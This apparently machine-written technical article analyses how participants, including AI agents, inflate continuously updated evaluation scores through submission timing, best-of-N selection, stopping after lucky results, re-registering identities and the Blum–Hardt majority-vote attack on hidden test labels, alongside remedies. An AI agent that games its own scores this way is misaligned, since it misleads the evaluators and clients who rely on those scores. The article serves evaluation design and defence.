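# Exploiting submission timing and frequency in continuously scored evaluations of AI agents

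## How continuous scoring works and what it leaves to the participant

An AI agent is a program, usually built around a large language model, that carries out multi-step tasks with little supervision. People who want to hire or compare agents need to measure how good they are, and many of these evaluations have no end date, so an agent's public score keeps changing as it completes more tasks. For example, an agent on an online marketplace might have a public score equal to the average of its last 50 results, with 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. The agent, or the company behind it, can choose when to take a task.

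Suppose a marketplace scores an agent by averaging its last 50 results, and the agent succeeds at 80% of ordinary tasks. Each new result replaces the oldest one. Replacing a failure can only raise the score by 0.02 or leave it unchanged, while replacing a success can only lower it by 0.02 or leave it unchanged. If the agent takes tasks as they come, its score will vary around 0.80 with a standard deviation of nearly 0.06. An agent that tracks its own record can do better by hurrying to replace failures and waiting for an easy task when a success is about to drop out. If its score reaches 0.90 by luck, it can also stop taking work, and the marketplace will keep showing 0.90 even though the agent is no better at the job.

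This is strategic timing, which means choosing when, how often or whether to submit to raise the aggregate score rather than improve the underlying performance. A submission here is anything that receives its own score, such as a finished task, a forecast or a new model. The participant is whoever makes the choice, whether a developer, a company or the agent itself. *Scoring & Incentives*, the documentation for Entangle, a small network that pays participants to relay messages between blockchains, describes a real version of the 50-task average. A participant's success rate over the last 50 tasks makes up 5% of their execution score.

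### From one examination to a stream of scores

In a one-off exam, everyone answers the same questions once, and nobody gains by turning up on a different day. Kovuru and Jannu (2026) explain in *CoArena* that AI benchmarks have mostly followed this pattern. Their makers fix a set of tasks at release and score every system against it once. There are good reasons to abandon this approach, since fixed questions leak into the data that developers train on and can't reflect changes in what people use agents for. Plomecka, Yan and colleagues (2026) add in *Schedule, Rank, Profile* that models, prompts and test software keep changing, so a one-time result becomes outdated.

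Continuous scoring is used in at least four settings. Model leaderboards such as Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena, then LMArena) rank language models by the votes of visitors who compare two anonymous answers. Metaculus, a website where people and programs forecast world events, offers a four-month tournament for forecasting bots through *FutureEval* (2026). Developers can join on any day, starting at zero points, and improve their bots during the season. In agent competitions, one example is EinsteinArena, which Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues built so that agents could post solutions to open mathematical problems on a live board, as described in *Harnessing the Collective Intelligence of AI Agents in the Wild* (2026). In paid agent networks, scores determine pay. Bittensor's *Understanding Incentive Mechanisms* describes a system in which validators continually score the work of "miners", who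 earn more of the network's currency for higher scores.

### The aggregation rules

A participant's potential gain from timing depends first on the aggregation rule, the formula that turns the stream of scores into the displayed number. Here $x_1, x_2, \dots$ are the successive scores, and $S_n$ is the number displayed after the $n$-th score.

The lifetime mean, $S_n = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} x_i$, weights every score equally, however old it is. The next score changes the mean by $(x_{n+1} - S_n)/(n+1)$, so a single score has less effect the more tasks a participant has completed. After a thousand perfect tasks, a complete failure lowers the mean by about a tenth of a percentage point.

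A fixed window averages only recent scores. The window can cover a set number of submissions, as in the marketplace case, where $S_n = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=n-T+1}^{n} x_i$ with $T = 50$. It can also cover a set number of days, in which case the score at time $t$ is the mean of all $x_i$ dated between $t - T$ and $t$. If a participant stops submitting, its average stays fixed under the first version, but under the second, old scores keep dropping out, so the average can rise as a bad week leaves the window.

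Operators often add corrections for volume, which bring choices of their own. Stone (2026), in *SwarmScore V1*, a start-up's draft for a marketplace reputation score that lapsed in September 2026, proposed a 90-day window and gave points for browser tasks by the formula

$$400 \times \frac{\text{successes}}{\text{tasks}} \times \min\left(1, \frac{\text{tasks}}{100}\right).$$

The last factor keeps an agent with one lucky success from showing a perfect score. The draft doesn't multiply the formula out, but below 100 tasks the number of tasks cancels, so the agent earns four points per success and loses nothing by failing. A failure lowers the score only beyond 100 tasks, so the sensible policy is to attempt every task until then and be selective afterward.

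The exponential moving average has no edge for old scores to fall off:

$$S_t = (1-\alpha)S_{t-1} + \alpha x_t.$$

A score from $k$ steps back has weight $\alpha(1-\alpha)^k$. In Coin Metrics' *Final Weight*, the rule for a paid forecasting network, $\alpha$ is about 0.0096, so a score's weight halves every 72 evaluations, or six hours. A day-old score counts one sixteenth as much as a new one.

Designers disagree about which of these rules is safer, and neither is obviously better. *3.2 Scoring Formula v1.0.0*, the documentation of another small network, prefers a window of 100 equally weighted tasks to exponential decay because it is "harder to time-exploit", but gives no argument for that claim. The marketplace case suggests the opposite, since a count window lets the participant see which score will disappear next. But the exponential average gives the newest scores the most weight, which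 helps a participant who knows when a client will look.

Some boards display the best score so far, $S_n = \max(x_1, \dots, x_n)$. EinsteinArena does this for each agent and problem, and IAB Workshop's *The GLEE Competition* (2026), a contest in bargaining, negotiation and persuasion, ranks each account once, by its best agent. The best score can never fall, so a participant who makes a bad submission loses only the effort of making it. This is mostly harmless on EinsteinArena, where a public program checks each solution and a better score reflects a better construction. Where scores depend partly on luck, taking the maximum also preserves lucky results. Bianchi and colleagues also require a minimum improvement before an agent can take first place, which is similar to the Ladder, a leaderboard algorithm that ignores small gains.

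Ratings from pairwise comparisons are instead computed from wins and losses. The Bradley–Terry model gives each participant $i$ a strength $\gamma_i > 0$ and puts the probability that $i$ beats $j$ at $\gamma_i/(\gamma_i + \gamma_j)$. The operator finds the strengths that best fit all the results so far and usually reports them on the chess Elo scale, as $400\log_{10}\gamma_i$, where a 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds of winning. Kovuru and Jannu point out that a rating updated after every vote depends on the order of the votes, while one periodically refitted to the whole record does not.

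### What the participant gets to choose

A participant may have up to six choices: whether to submit, when to submit, how often to submit, how much risk to take, when to stop, and when to start again under a new identity. Operators vary widely in which of these choices they allow.

Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, the site's rulebook as of April 2026, lets any provider test several variants of an unreleased model under anonymous labels if capacity permits. The provider can withdraw a variant before its rating has settled. Once testing begins on a model already open to the public, nobody can pause the testing, and Arena publishes the score at the end. Arena also drops a model if its provider closes access within 30 days of launch.

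The number of questions a bot answered affected its rank in Metaculus's spring 2026 bot tournament, where 173 bots faced 297 scored questions. Two bots that answered only 51 and 137 questions had average scores good enough for the top five, but they finished 41st and 21st because the tournament ranks bots by the sum of their "spot peer scores". As *What AI forecasting strategy works best* explains, these scores compare a bot's forecast at one moment with the geometric mean of its rivals' forecasts. The two bots may have been lucky on a small number of questions. Summing the scores gives a bot a reason to answer more questions if it expects to beat its peers, but a bot that expects to do worse than them is better off not answering, which scores zero.

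Risk matters whenever the scoring rule is not a plain average. Suppose one method always scores 70 and another scores 50 or 90 with equal probability. Under a lifetime mean, with the number of submissions fixed in advance, the two have the same expected score. If the board shows the best of three submissions, the second method gets a 90 seven times in eight, for an expected score of 85.

Participants can gain by re-registering under a new name when the operator rates newcomers above known poor performers. Entangle gives newcomers a neutral reliability score of 0.50, so a participant whose average has fallen to 0.30 would score higher on reliability by starting over. Reliability has a weight of 5%, however, so the change would add only 0.01 to its execution score. Some operators discourage re-registration. Metaculus allows one prize-eligible bot per user. EinsteinArena requires each new agent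 to solve a small computational puzzle before it can register, but does not ask who runs the agent.

Elsewhere, identities cost almost nothing. Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, studied ERC-8004, a set of public registries where agents record identities and feedback on three blockchains. They counted more than 170,000 registered agents by May 2026, most of them placeholders, and put the median cost of fabricating or destroying a reputation at 5.5 cents on Ethereum and less than half a cent on the other two chains. *Anduin* (2026), a proposal for rating agents that buy services from one another, explains why it is difficult to fix this by charging more for an identity. Many of the agents' payments are for less than a cent, and a check can cost far more than the payment.

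Game Arena, the Google DeepMind and Kaggle platform on which language models play chess, poker and eight other games, is at the other extreme. Plomecka and colleagues use a scheduler that picks the pairings and requests more matches between models whose relative ranking is still uncertain. They contrast this with sites for human players, such as Lichess, where people choose when to play. Developers on Game Arena cannot choose when their models play or against whom. However, a change to the software around a model enters as a new submission, so developers still partly control the number of entries.

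Nearly all of this comes from operators' own rules and from prices, which are much better evidence of what participants can do than of how many do it.

### Where the gain comes from

A participant can gain from timing in three ways, and each needs a different cure.

One way to raise a public score without improving is to select among noisy scores. Suppose a score is $x_i = q + \varepsilon_i$, where $q$ is the participant's real quality and $\varepsilon_i$ is luck that averages to zero. Any choice that keeps lucky scores and drops unlucky ones raises the public score above $q$ without changing $q$. Participants can do this by submitting many times and keeping the best result, withdrawing weak entries, or stopping after a high score. In *When Agents Slow Down*, Liu, Mang and colleagues (2026) prove that ten times as many independent attempts are worth 400 Elo points. The best-known evidence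 comes from *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), an audit of Chatbot Arena that drew on two million comparisons and 243 models. In the most extreme case it reports, one provider tested 27 private variants before making one model public, which ranked second.

Exploiting information leaked by feedback requires more of the participant, who must read its scores and use them to change the next submission while the hidden test data stay the same. Hardt and Recht (2021) observe in *Patterns, Predictions, and Actions* that the $k$-th model in such a sequence can incorporate at least $k-1$ bits of information about how the earlier models performed. The new model may truly be better on those test questions but no better on any others. Using new questions for every submission would prevent this, but not selection, because luck would still vary from one submission to the next.

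The remaining source is the incentive to shift effort or risk over time. Every score can be accurate while the participant changes how it works. For example, it might try hard while its average rests on only a few scores, then ease off once the record is long enough that new scores barely move the average. More precise scoring doesn't help when the scores are already accurate. There is little direct evidence of this in AI agents, and most of what researchers know comes from economics and from online markets, where human sellers have had ratings to protect for decades.

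None of the three requires bad intent, though some cases are deliberate. In *Multiple dead submissions*, an undated forum thread from an agent competition on the site AIcrowd, a contestant reasoned that an unchanged agent would reach the top score if they could "submit it enough times". The organiser replied that this would hardly be "in the spirit of the competition". But a laboratory that tests twenty variants because it happened to build twenty, then releases the highest-scoring one, gets the same upward bias without intending to game the evaluation.

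LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* argued, roughly, that larger laboratories submit more models because they develop more. It added that entering the same version of a model twice gives scores within the margin of error, such as 1069 and 1054. Both points are fair, but neither removes the bias, because a laboratory that selects its best score can benefit from a 15-point gap that reflects no difference in quality.

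Feedback can also lead developers to fit the test without meaning to. Hardt and Recht describe ordinary model building as a loop in which each result informs the next design. A developer who keeps whatever raised the score has begun to fit the test, so a ban on cheating would not prevent most of this fitting.

### What counts as resistance

A scoring system resists strategic timing if no timing strategy raises a participant's expected aggregate score above what steady honest participation would earn. Let $\sigma_0$ be the plan of doing one's ordinary work at a regular pace under one name, and let $\sigma$ be any other plan for when, how often and whether to submit, including plans to stop early or return as a stranger. Resistance means

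$$\mathbb{E}[S \mid \sigma] \le \mathbb{E}[S \mid \sigma_0] \quad \text{for every } \sigma,$$

whatever the participant's quality. Lucky participants will still come out ahead now and then; they just can't plan on it. Where prizes go by rank the condition is too weak, because a participant in tenth place may want a gamble that leaves its expected score exactly where it was.

Even the plain lifetime mean fails this test if the participant can stop at will. Suppose a participant that succeeds at half its tasks stops after the first task if it succeeds, and otherwise stops after the second. It has a 50% chance of scoring 1, a 25% chance of scoring 0.5 and a 25% chance of scoring 0, so its expected score is 0.625, although its true success rate is 0.5. Fixing the number of tasks in advance removes this advantage, but then someone other than the participant has to decide how much it works. That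 is easy to arrange on a platform like Game Arena and much harder in an open market.

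## Submitting many times and keeping the best score

Best-of-N selection means submitting $N$ entries and keeping only the highest score. The expected gain depends on the number of entries, how noisy each score is, and how correlated the noise is across entries.

### The expected maximum

Suppose all $N$ entries have the same real quality, with scores $x_i = q + \varepsilon_i$ as before, and the errors $\varepsilon_i$ are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation $\sigma$. The highest score falls below some value $x$ only if all $N$ scores do. That has probability $\Phi((x-q)/\sigma)^N$, where $\Phi$ is the standard normal distribution function and $\varphi$ its density. Differentiating gives the density of the highest score, and averaging over that density gives

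$$\mathbb{E}[\max_i x_i] = q + \sigma\, m_N, \qquad m_N = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} z\, N \varphi(z)\, \Phi(z)^{N-1}\, dz.$$

The multiplier $m_N$ is 0.56 for two entries, 1.54 for ten, 2.00 for 27 and only 2.51 for a hundred, so a participant gains more from the first ten entries than from the next ninety.

Errors in the scores of different entries are often correlated. For example, two versions of a model that answer the same test questions will both benefit if the questions happen to suit them. If every pair of scores has correlation $\rho$, each error splits into a common part and a private part, $\varepsilon_i = \sigma(\sqrt{\rho}\,G + \sqrt{1-\rho}\,\eta_i)$, with $G$ and the $\eta_i$ independent standard normal variables. The common part $G$ moves all the scores together, so the expected gain from picking the highest shrinks to $\sigma\sqrt{1-\rho}\; m_N$.

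Take a rating with a 95% interval of ±21 points. A normal interval of that kind extends 1.96 standard deviations each way, so $\sigma$ is about 10.7 points, and the expected gains in points are these:

| Entries | $\rho = 0$ | $\rho = 0.5$ | $\rho = 0.9$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6.0 | 4.3 | 1.9 |
| 3 | 9.1 | 6.4 | 2.9 |
| 10 | 16.5 | 11.6 | 5.2 |
| 27 | 21.4 | 15.1 | 6.8 |
| 50 | 24.1 | 17.0 | 7.6 |

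An interval that wide is realistic for a new model on Arena. Singh and colleagues calculate in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that a score has a standard deviation of about $347/\sqrt{n}$ points after $n$ votes against equally strong opponents. That is 11 points after 1,000 votes, the minimum Arena requires before it treats a rating as stable, and 6.3 points after 3,000.

### Twenty-seven private variants

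Arena's public data leave out the private tests, so Singh and colleagues looked for them by using the site. Between January and March 2025 they collected 5,864 battles, about 150 a day, and asked the anonymous models who they were. They followed up with questions likely to end in a tie, such as what the capital of England is, to avoid disturbing the rankings. They attributed a model to a company if it consistently named that company as its maker. They counted 27 private variants from Meta before the release of its Llama 4 models, 10 from Google and 7 from Amazon. Arena's separate board for image tasks had 16 more from Meta.

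Self-identification is an imperfect guide, and the three months included Meta's big launch, so the counts probably understate testing by companies that launched at other times. The team discloses that most of its members worked at Cohere, which enters its own models on Arena. The main gap in the evidence is that the team never saw the private variants' scores, so it had to estimate how much tries like the ones it documented for Meta help.

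They did this partly by simulating a family of variants with an average score of 1200. They generated battles for each variant, fitted ratings to the results and recorded the highest. The revised paper gives two figures for the gain. A summary box still says about 100 points from 10 variants, while the main text and appendix say about 50 points from 20. The 50-point figure is the valid one, since the appendix explains how they obtained it. The 100-point figure seems to be left over from the first version, which LMArena had criticised for drawing scores from a normal distribution with an arbitrary variance.

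That criticism still applies in part. By the formula above, a gain of 50 points from 20 entries requires scores with a standard deviation of about 27 points. Voting noise at 3,000 votes has a standard deviation of only 6 points, which adds little to the total because variances add. The rest comes from assuming that the variants really differ in quality.

Real differences matter a great deal to the argument. Let the variants' true scores vary with standard deviation $\sigma_{\text{true}}$ and the voting noise have standard deviation $\sigma_{\text{noise}}$, so that the observed scores have $\sigma_{\text{total}}^2 = \sigma_{\text{true}}^2 + \sigma_{\text{noise}}^2$. The expected gain from keeping the best is $\sigma_{\text{total}}\, m_N$, and it divides in proportion to the variances:

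$$\underbrace{\frac{\sigma_{\text{true}}^2}{\sigma_{\text{total}}}\, m_N}_{\text{better model}} \;+\; \underbrace{\frac{\sigma_{\text{noise}}^2}{\sigma_{\text{total}}}\, m_N}_{\text{luck}}.$$

Singh and colleagues consider 50 variants with $\sigma_{\text{true}} = 20$ and 3,000 votes each, and put the resulting "selection bias" at about 56 points. The exact multiplier gives 47. About 43 of those points are real, in that Arena's voters prefer the chosen variant to the average one, and more votes would confirm this. The other 4 or so are luck. Singh and colleagues are right that the 43 points don't vanish as votes accumulate, but calling them bias seems wrong if the provider releases the model it tested.

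The advantage can still be unfair. In another of their simulations, a model family with a lower average overtakes a stronger family because its maker tests many variants while the rival maker enters only one. The rival may have had an equally good variant but no way of knowing which one it was.

They also ran a small experiment with real votes in March 2025, entering the same model, Cohere's Aya-Vision-8B, twice under different names. One copy scored 1052 and the other 1069, with four models ranked between them. They stopped at two copies because each entry used up volunteers' votes. Two versions of a larger model, Aya-Vision-32B, each of which did well on different internal tests, scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

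For the identical pair, the difference between two such scores has a standard deviation of about 15 points, so a gap of 17 or more should occur about a quarter of the time. The 38-point gap between the larger models is a little over two standard deviations and probably reflects some real difference as well as noise.

### LMArena's reply and the current policy

LMArena's point that the identical entries had overlapping confidence intervals (it gives the lower score as 1054) doesn't help a reader who sees only the higher score. LMArena also estimates that luck alone adds about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes each. Singh and colleagues get 17.7 for the same case, but they approximate the multiplier as $\sqrt{2\ln N}$, which gives 2.80 at $N = 50$. The exact multiplier is 2.25, which gives 14.3 points. So the two sides are much closer on the effect of noise than the tone of their exchange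 suggests. They mostly disagree about how much real variants differ and whether to count that as a distortion.

LMArena's best argument is that the bias fades, because the votes that a model collects after release are new and nobody has selected them. How fast it fades depends on what happens to the old votes. If a model enters the public board with $n_0$ selected votes and an initial bias of $b$, and all votes count about equally, then after $n_1$ fresh votes the remaining bias is roughly

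$$b \cdot \frac{n_0}{n_0 + n_1}.$$

If a score based on 3,000 old votes has a bias of 11 points, adding 2,000 fresh votes reduces the bias to 6.6 points. Adding 27,000 instead would reduce it to about one point. LMArena's claim that the bias "quickly goes to zero" is therefore too strong unless the old votes are discarded.

LMArena defended its record on equal access partly by noting that it had helped Cohere test nine models in 2025, two to three times as many as xAI or OpenAI. If every provider tested the same number of equally noisy variants, all the scores would rise by about the same amount and the ranking would stay fair. In practice, the numbers ranged from 0 to 27. Singh and colleagues saw no private models from academic laboratories, and they suspect that many providers didn't know they could test several variants privately. LMArena's testing rules had been public since March 2024,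 but in the same reply it promised that a future version would explicitly say that multiple variants are allowed, which suggests that the earlier rules were not fully clear.

Arena's policy, as revised on 30 April 2026, allows providers to test multiple variants of a model. Arena shares each result privately with the provider and then removes the variant, and the public board lists only models that the public can use. The policy sets no fixed limit on the number of variants and does not require the scores of dropped variants to be published.

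Two changes do help. In 2025 LMArena planned to label a score "provisional" until it had 2,000 fresh votes, but only if the provider had tested more than ten variants in parallel. A provider with exactly ten would have gained $1.54\sigma$ without any label. The 2026 policy marks the score of every model tested anonymously as preliminary until it has "enough" fresh votes, without specifying a number. Providers that launch a model on Arena before its general release must also confirm in writing that the Arena and public versions are identical. If the versions turn out to differ, Arena removes the model until it can test the public one. This prevents a different exploit, in which a provider tunes one model for the board and sells another.

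The policy doesn't specify whether the pre-release votes still count toward the rating after the preliminary label is removed. If they do, some of the bias remains.

### How many hidden tries a lead can survive

Readers of a leaderboard usually know neither $N$ nor $\rho$, so they can't subtract the expected gain. Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, instead ask how many hidden tries a provider could have made before its published lead over a rival stopped being good evidence that any of its variants is better.

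Their calculation begins with the lead divided by its standard error, $z$. An ordinary one-sided test at the 5% level accepts the lead as real if $z$ exceeds 1.645. Now suppose that the provider privately scored $k$ sibling models and submitted the best. The case hardest to tell apart from real superiority is the one in which all $k$ siblings are exactly as good as the rival, so Yang and Chen compute how often the best of them would show a lead of $z$ or more by luck:

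$$p_k(z) = \mathbb{E}_H\!\left[1 - \Phi\!\left(\frac{z - \sqrt{r}\,H}{\sqrt{1-r}}\right)^{k}\right], \qquad r = 1 - \frac{1-\rho_w}{2(1-\rho_b)}.$$

Here $H$ is a standard normal variable, $\rho_w$ is the correlation between siblings' scores, and $\rho_b$ is the correlation between a sibling's score and the rival's. The value $r$ is the correlation between the siblings' *leads*. It is one half even when all the scores are independent, because every lead subtracts the same rival's score. The largest $k$ that keeps $p_k(z)$ at or below 0.05 is the largest number of hidden tries at which the lead is still significant. Nobody outside the company knows $\rho_w$, so Yang and Chen report this number as a curve, with one value for each minimum correlation a reader is willing to assume.

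With $\rho_b = 0.5$ and 27 hidden tries, the lead must reach $z = 2.68$ if the siblings' scores correlate at 0.56 or more, but only 2.31 if they correlate at 0.86 or more. The standard Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted error rate by the number of tries and assumes nothing about correlation, requires 2.90.

The correlation is awkward to measure because it depends on how the score weights the questions. Yang and Chen fine-tuned five sibling versions of a small language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, and tested them on MMLU, which has 14,042 multiple-choice exam questions, and GSM8K, which has 1,319 school mathematics problems. Pooled over all the questions, the siblings' results correlated at about 0.90. But the ranked score was the plain average of the two benchmark results, which gave the small benchmark as much weight as the large one. GSM8K therefore supplied about 91% of the score's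 variance, and the siblings agreed much less on it. The correlation between their actual scores was 0.46. Using this figure instead of the pooled one raises $\sqrt{1-\rho}$ in the earlier formula from 0.32 to 0.73, so someone who used the pooled figure would underestimate the gain from selection by more than half.

The family's correlation of 0.46 applies only if a new test would draw new questions on the same subjects. When the mix of MMLU subjects varied as well, the correlation rose to 0.92. Training method also made a large difference. Among variants of a 7-billion-parameter model, those trained on preference comparisons had a median score correlation of 0.81, against 0.56 for those trained on worked examples.

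They then applied the method to the Open LLM Leaderboard, which ranked models by their average on six fixed benchmarks. In 391 of 394 pairs of adjacent models from different providers, the higher model's lead failed the ordinary test, which makes no allowance for hidden tries. The median $z$ was 0.17. Nearly all these leads would therefore have been too small to show that the higher model was better even if each model had been submitted only once. Such closely spaced scores also make selection more rewarding for anyone who cares about rank, since a gain of one standard deviation can move a model above many neighbours.

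Hidden tries did matter for first place. The top model led its nearest rival from another provider by $z = 2.61$. That lead still counts as evidence with up to 17 tries if the siblings' scores correlate at 0.56 or more, and up to 13 if the assumed minimum is 0.42. When Yang and Chen allowed for uncertainty in the inputs they had estimated from the winner's own results, the limit of 17 fell to 8. At 27 tries, the lead counts as evidence only if every pair of siblings correlates at 0.85 or more. A fourth-place claim on the second version of the board, with $z = 3.01$, passed at a minimum correlation of 0.56 under every treatment they tried.

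None of this is evidence that the top model's maker hid anything. The figure of 27 comes from Meta's tests on Arena, a different platform. The board's own history shows only that repeated entry was normal. Its 1,663 organisations made 10,019 public submissions, and 3.2% of the organisations made at least 27 each. The method also assumes that the provider fixed its set of variants before seeing any scores, so it doesn't cover variants built in response to feedback, which can raise the score more.

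Each battle on Arena produces a separate vote, and when Yang and Chen refitted ratings to 135,632 public battles, the errors in the scores of models from the same provider had a correlation close to zero. A provider that tests variants there therefore gets nearly the full gain in the $\rho = 0$ column of the table above.

### Resubmitting an unchanged agent

Best-of-N selection is even simpler without variants. An agent's results vary from run to run, so a participant can submit the same program repeatedly and keep the best score.

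In the AIcrowd thread *Multiple dead submissions*, a contestant planned to submit repeatedly and keep the best score, having noticed that the agent could sometimes score 10 on each of the random seeds that set up the test episodes. The site scored every submission on five episodes. If the agent had an even chance of a 10 on each episode, independently, it would get a perfect set once in 32 submissions on average. The organisers had by then raised the daily limit from 5 submissions to 20 because people needed more attempts to fix faulty entries. At 20 a day, the contestant could expect to wait less than two days for a perfect set. With a 30% chance per episode, the wait would be about three weeks.

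Some competitions reward repeated submission. On the data-science contest site DrivenData, participants see their scores on one part of the test data during a contest, and a hidden part helps decide the winner. In a forum thread opened by BorisV, staff confirmed that the site automatically uses each participant's best submission. Another participant objected that this made the contest "like a lottery". They said that changing only the random seed of their best model produced a score that would still rank fourth or fifth on the public leaderboard, which gave people a reason to keep resubmitting the same model with different seeds in the hope that one version would win on the hidden data. Staff replied that submission limits prevented anyone from winning by volume, and that public scores were a fair guide to hidden ones.

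Submission limits help less than one might think. In a second DrivenData thread, started by wdong, staff gave the limit as three submissions a day, which allows 90 entries over a 30-day contest. If the scores were independent, keeping the best of 90 would give an expected gain of about $2.5\sigma$. Copies of one model scored on the same hidden data have strongly correlated scores, and at a correlation of 0.9 the expected gain drops to about $0.8\sigma$. That can still be enough to change the ranking when the leaders are close together.

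A participant in BorisV's thread pointed out that the rule also encourages people to build models that are as volatile as possible, provided that their average isn't too low. According to the formula, with 90 independent entries, adding one point to the standard deviation makes up for losing two and a half points of average quality, and the sponsor ends up with a model it would not want to use.

In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) measured how much scores vary between identical runs of coding agents, which write and test software on their own. Each agent had to improve a program that predicts late flights. The score was the program's AUC, the chance that it ranks a late flight above a punctual one, on a million flights the agents never saw. They ran six combinations of agent and language model 52 times each under fixed settings. The typical standard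 deviation between identical runs was 0.0107, while the averages of the six combinations were spread over only 0.0095. In comparisons based on three runs each, the weaker combination came out ahead between 28% and 44% of the time.

Keeping the best of three runs, chosen on a separate set of flights after excluding runs that broke the rules, raised the AUC by a median of 0.0081. The formula predicts 0.0090 for a perfect choice. Almost all of the gain was real, since scoring noise on a million flights is about 0.0005. A customer who pays for three attempts and keeps the best program does get a better program. But a marketplace rating based on that program overstates how well the agent usually does for a customer who pays for one attempt.

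A leaderboard that shows only the best of many runs also tends to favour runs that broke the rules, which the normal formula doesn't account for. Ten of the 312 runs broke the task's rules on the use of data, for example by training on the labelled file meant for evaluation, including the seven highest-scoring runs. Excluding all ten lowered the best AUC from 0.8293 to 0.7695 but barely changed the spread between the averages.

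Broader benchmarks show the same instability. Bjarnason and colleagues, cited by Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka, ran six agent configurations ten times each, at two settings of randomness, on 500 software-repair tasks from SWE-bench Verified. A configuration's success rate varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points between runs. With a standard deviation of 1.5 points, reporting the best of ten runs would add about 2.3 points to the score without any improvement in the agent.

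### Remedies

Singh and colleagues want every score published, including those of private variants, with no right to withdraw any. Publication alone wouldn't lower the winning score, but it would show how many tries it took, and anyone could average the scores of identical entries. They also propose a strict limit on the number of variants, with three as an example. A limit of three cuts the multiplier from 2.00 to 0.85, provided it covers a whole launch. Their summary describes a limit on variants tested at the same time, which would let a provider run one batch after another.

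Private testing does have honest uses. LMArena argues that a good benchmark should help providers find their best model, and the split between real gains and luck supports that. But that doesn't justify keeping the scores secret after the launch.

An operator who knows the number of tries can correct for it, either by subtracting $\sigma\sqrt{1-\rho}\,m_N$ or by demanding a larger lead. Subtraction overcorrects when a provider's variants really differed, because it removes real improvement along with luck. Yang and Chen suggest that operators ask for a count of candidates and a record of how the provider chose them, then publish the sensitivity curve. They concede that a declared count proves little. On a fixed public benchmark, the count is nearly impossible to know because developers can run the test privately as often as they like. Arena already has the count that matters in its own records,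 because it ran all the anonymous tests itself and rejecting a variant based on other data doesn't select for luck in Arena's votes.

Removing the choice of which score to keep is cleaner. wdong asked DrivenData to make participants pick a fixed number of submissions for the final ranking. If a participant must name one entry before seeing any hidden score, $N$ is 1 and the expected gain from luck is zero. If they name two and the better one counts, the expected gain is at most $0.56\sigma$. ARC Prize's *Competition Mode* applies the same idea to whole runs. Developers must use it to appear on ARC Prize's unverified leaderboard of game-playing agents. An agent can open only one scorecard and enter each game environment only once. It can't see its score during the run, and skipped environments still count, so it can't improve the total by avoiding the hard ones.

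Committing in advance leaves the result exposed to one unlucky run. The AIcrowd organiser used a better method, treating the live leaderboard as tentative and re-running the top entries on many more episodes before awarding prizes. If single-episode scores have standard deviation $s$, a five-episode score has a standard deviation of $0.45s$, and the best of 20 identical submissions will overstate the agent's performance by about $0.83s$ on average. Re-running that agent on 500 fresh episodes gives a score with zero expected excess and a standard deviation of only $0.045s$. The organiser doesn't need to know how many tries there were or how correlated they were, or to trust anyone's account of them.

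Luck still has some effect on the choice of finalists, since a weak entry with a lucky score can displace a better one. Inviting more finalists, and only one per participant, reduces this effect but requires more computing. The organiser in *Multiple dead submissions* also suggested adding episodes until the leaders differed by a statistically significant amount. With an ordinary test, checking repeatedly until the result looks significant produces false winners more often than the stated error rate. Fixing the number of episodes beforehand or using a test designed for repeated checking avoids this problem.

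A leaderboard that never closes has no finalists to re-test. The nearest equivalent is to rate a newly released model only on votes cast after its release, with a wider uncertainty interval for the first few weeks. This would remove the selection bias from the first new vote onward, as long as the provider can't stop the count when the score happens to be high.

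## Using feedback from repeated submissions to overfit a test

A participant that only keeps the best of N scores ignores most of the information in those scores. Suppose it changes ten answers on a yes/no test and its score rises by four questions. Seven of the changes must have been right and three wrong. The participant can keep all ten, then reverse five of them in its next submission to narrow down where the three mistakes are. This is adaptive reuse of the hidden test data. It lets the participant build on what it learned from earlier submissions, whereas under best-of-N selection each new submission has to get lucky independently of the others.

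### The boosting attack

Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, describe an attack that requires no knowledge of the task at all. The test has $n$ yes/no questions with hidden answers, and the leaderboard shows the share that a submission got right. The participant does the following:

1. Write $k$ lists of $n$ answers, flipping a coin for every answer.
2. Submit each list and note its score.
3. Throw away the lists that score below one half.
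4. For each question, take the majority answer among the remaining lists, and submit the result.

Here is a case with five questions and four random lists.

| | Q1 | Q2 | Q3 | Q4 | Q5 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden answers | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | |
| List A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 3/5 |
| List B | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3/5 |
| List C | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 3/5 |
| List D | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2/5 |
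| Majority of A, B and C | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4/5 |

The participant drops list D and takes a majority vote of the other three, which gives the correct answer to every question but the last. Best-of-N selection would have scored only 3/5. Four random lists will often do worse than these, but the gain becomes reliable with more lists.

The reason is that a list that beats one half must agree with the hidden answers slightly more often than a coin would. A random list's score has a standard deviation of $1/(2\sqrt{n})$, and the lists above one half exceed it by about $0.4/\sqrt{n}$ on average. That edge is tiny for a single list. But about $k/2$ lists survive, and in a vote the edge adds up in proportion to their number while the random scatter grows only with its square root. When $k$ is well below $n$, the majority list scores about

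$$\frac12 + \frac{1}{\pi}\sqrt{\frac{k}{2n}} \;\approx\; \frac12 + 0.23\sqrt{\frac{k}{n}}.$$

The false gain is therefore of order $\sqrt{k/n}$, and four times as many submissions double it. With 4,000 questions the expected scores are roughly these:

| Submissions | Best single list | Majority vote | Either one on new questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 52% | 54% | 50% |
| 400 | 52% | 57% | 50% |
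| 1,600 | 53% | 64% | 50% |

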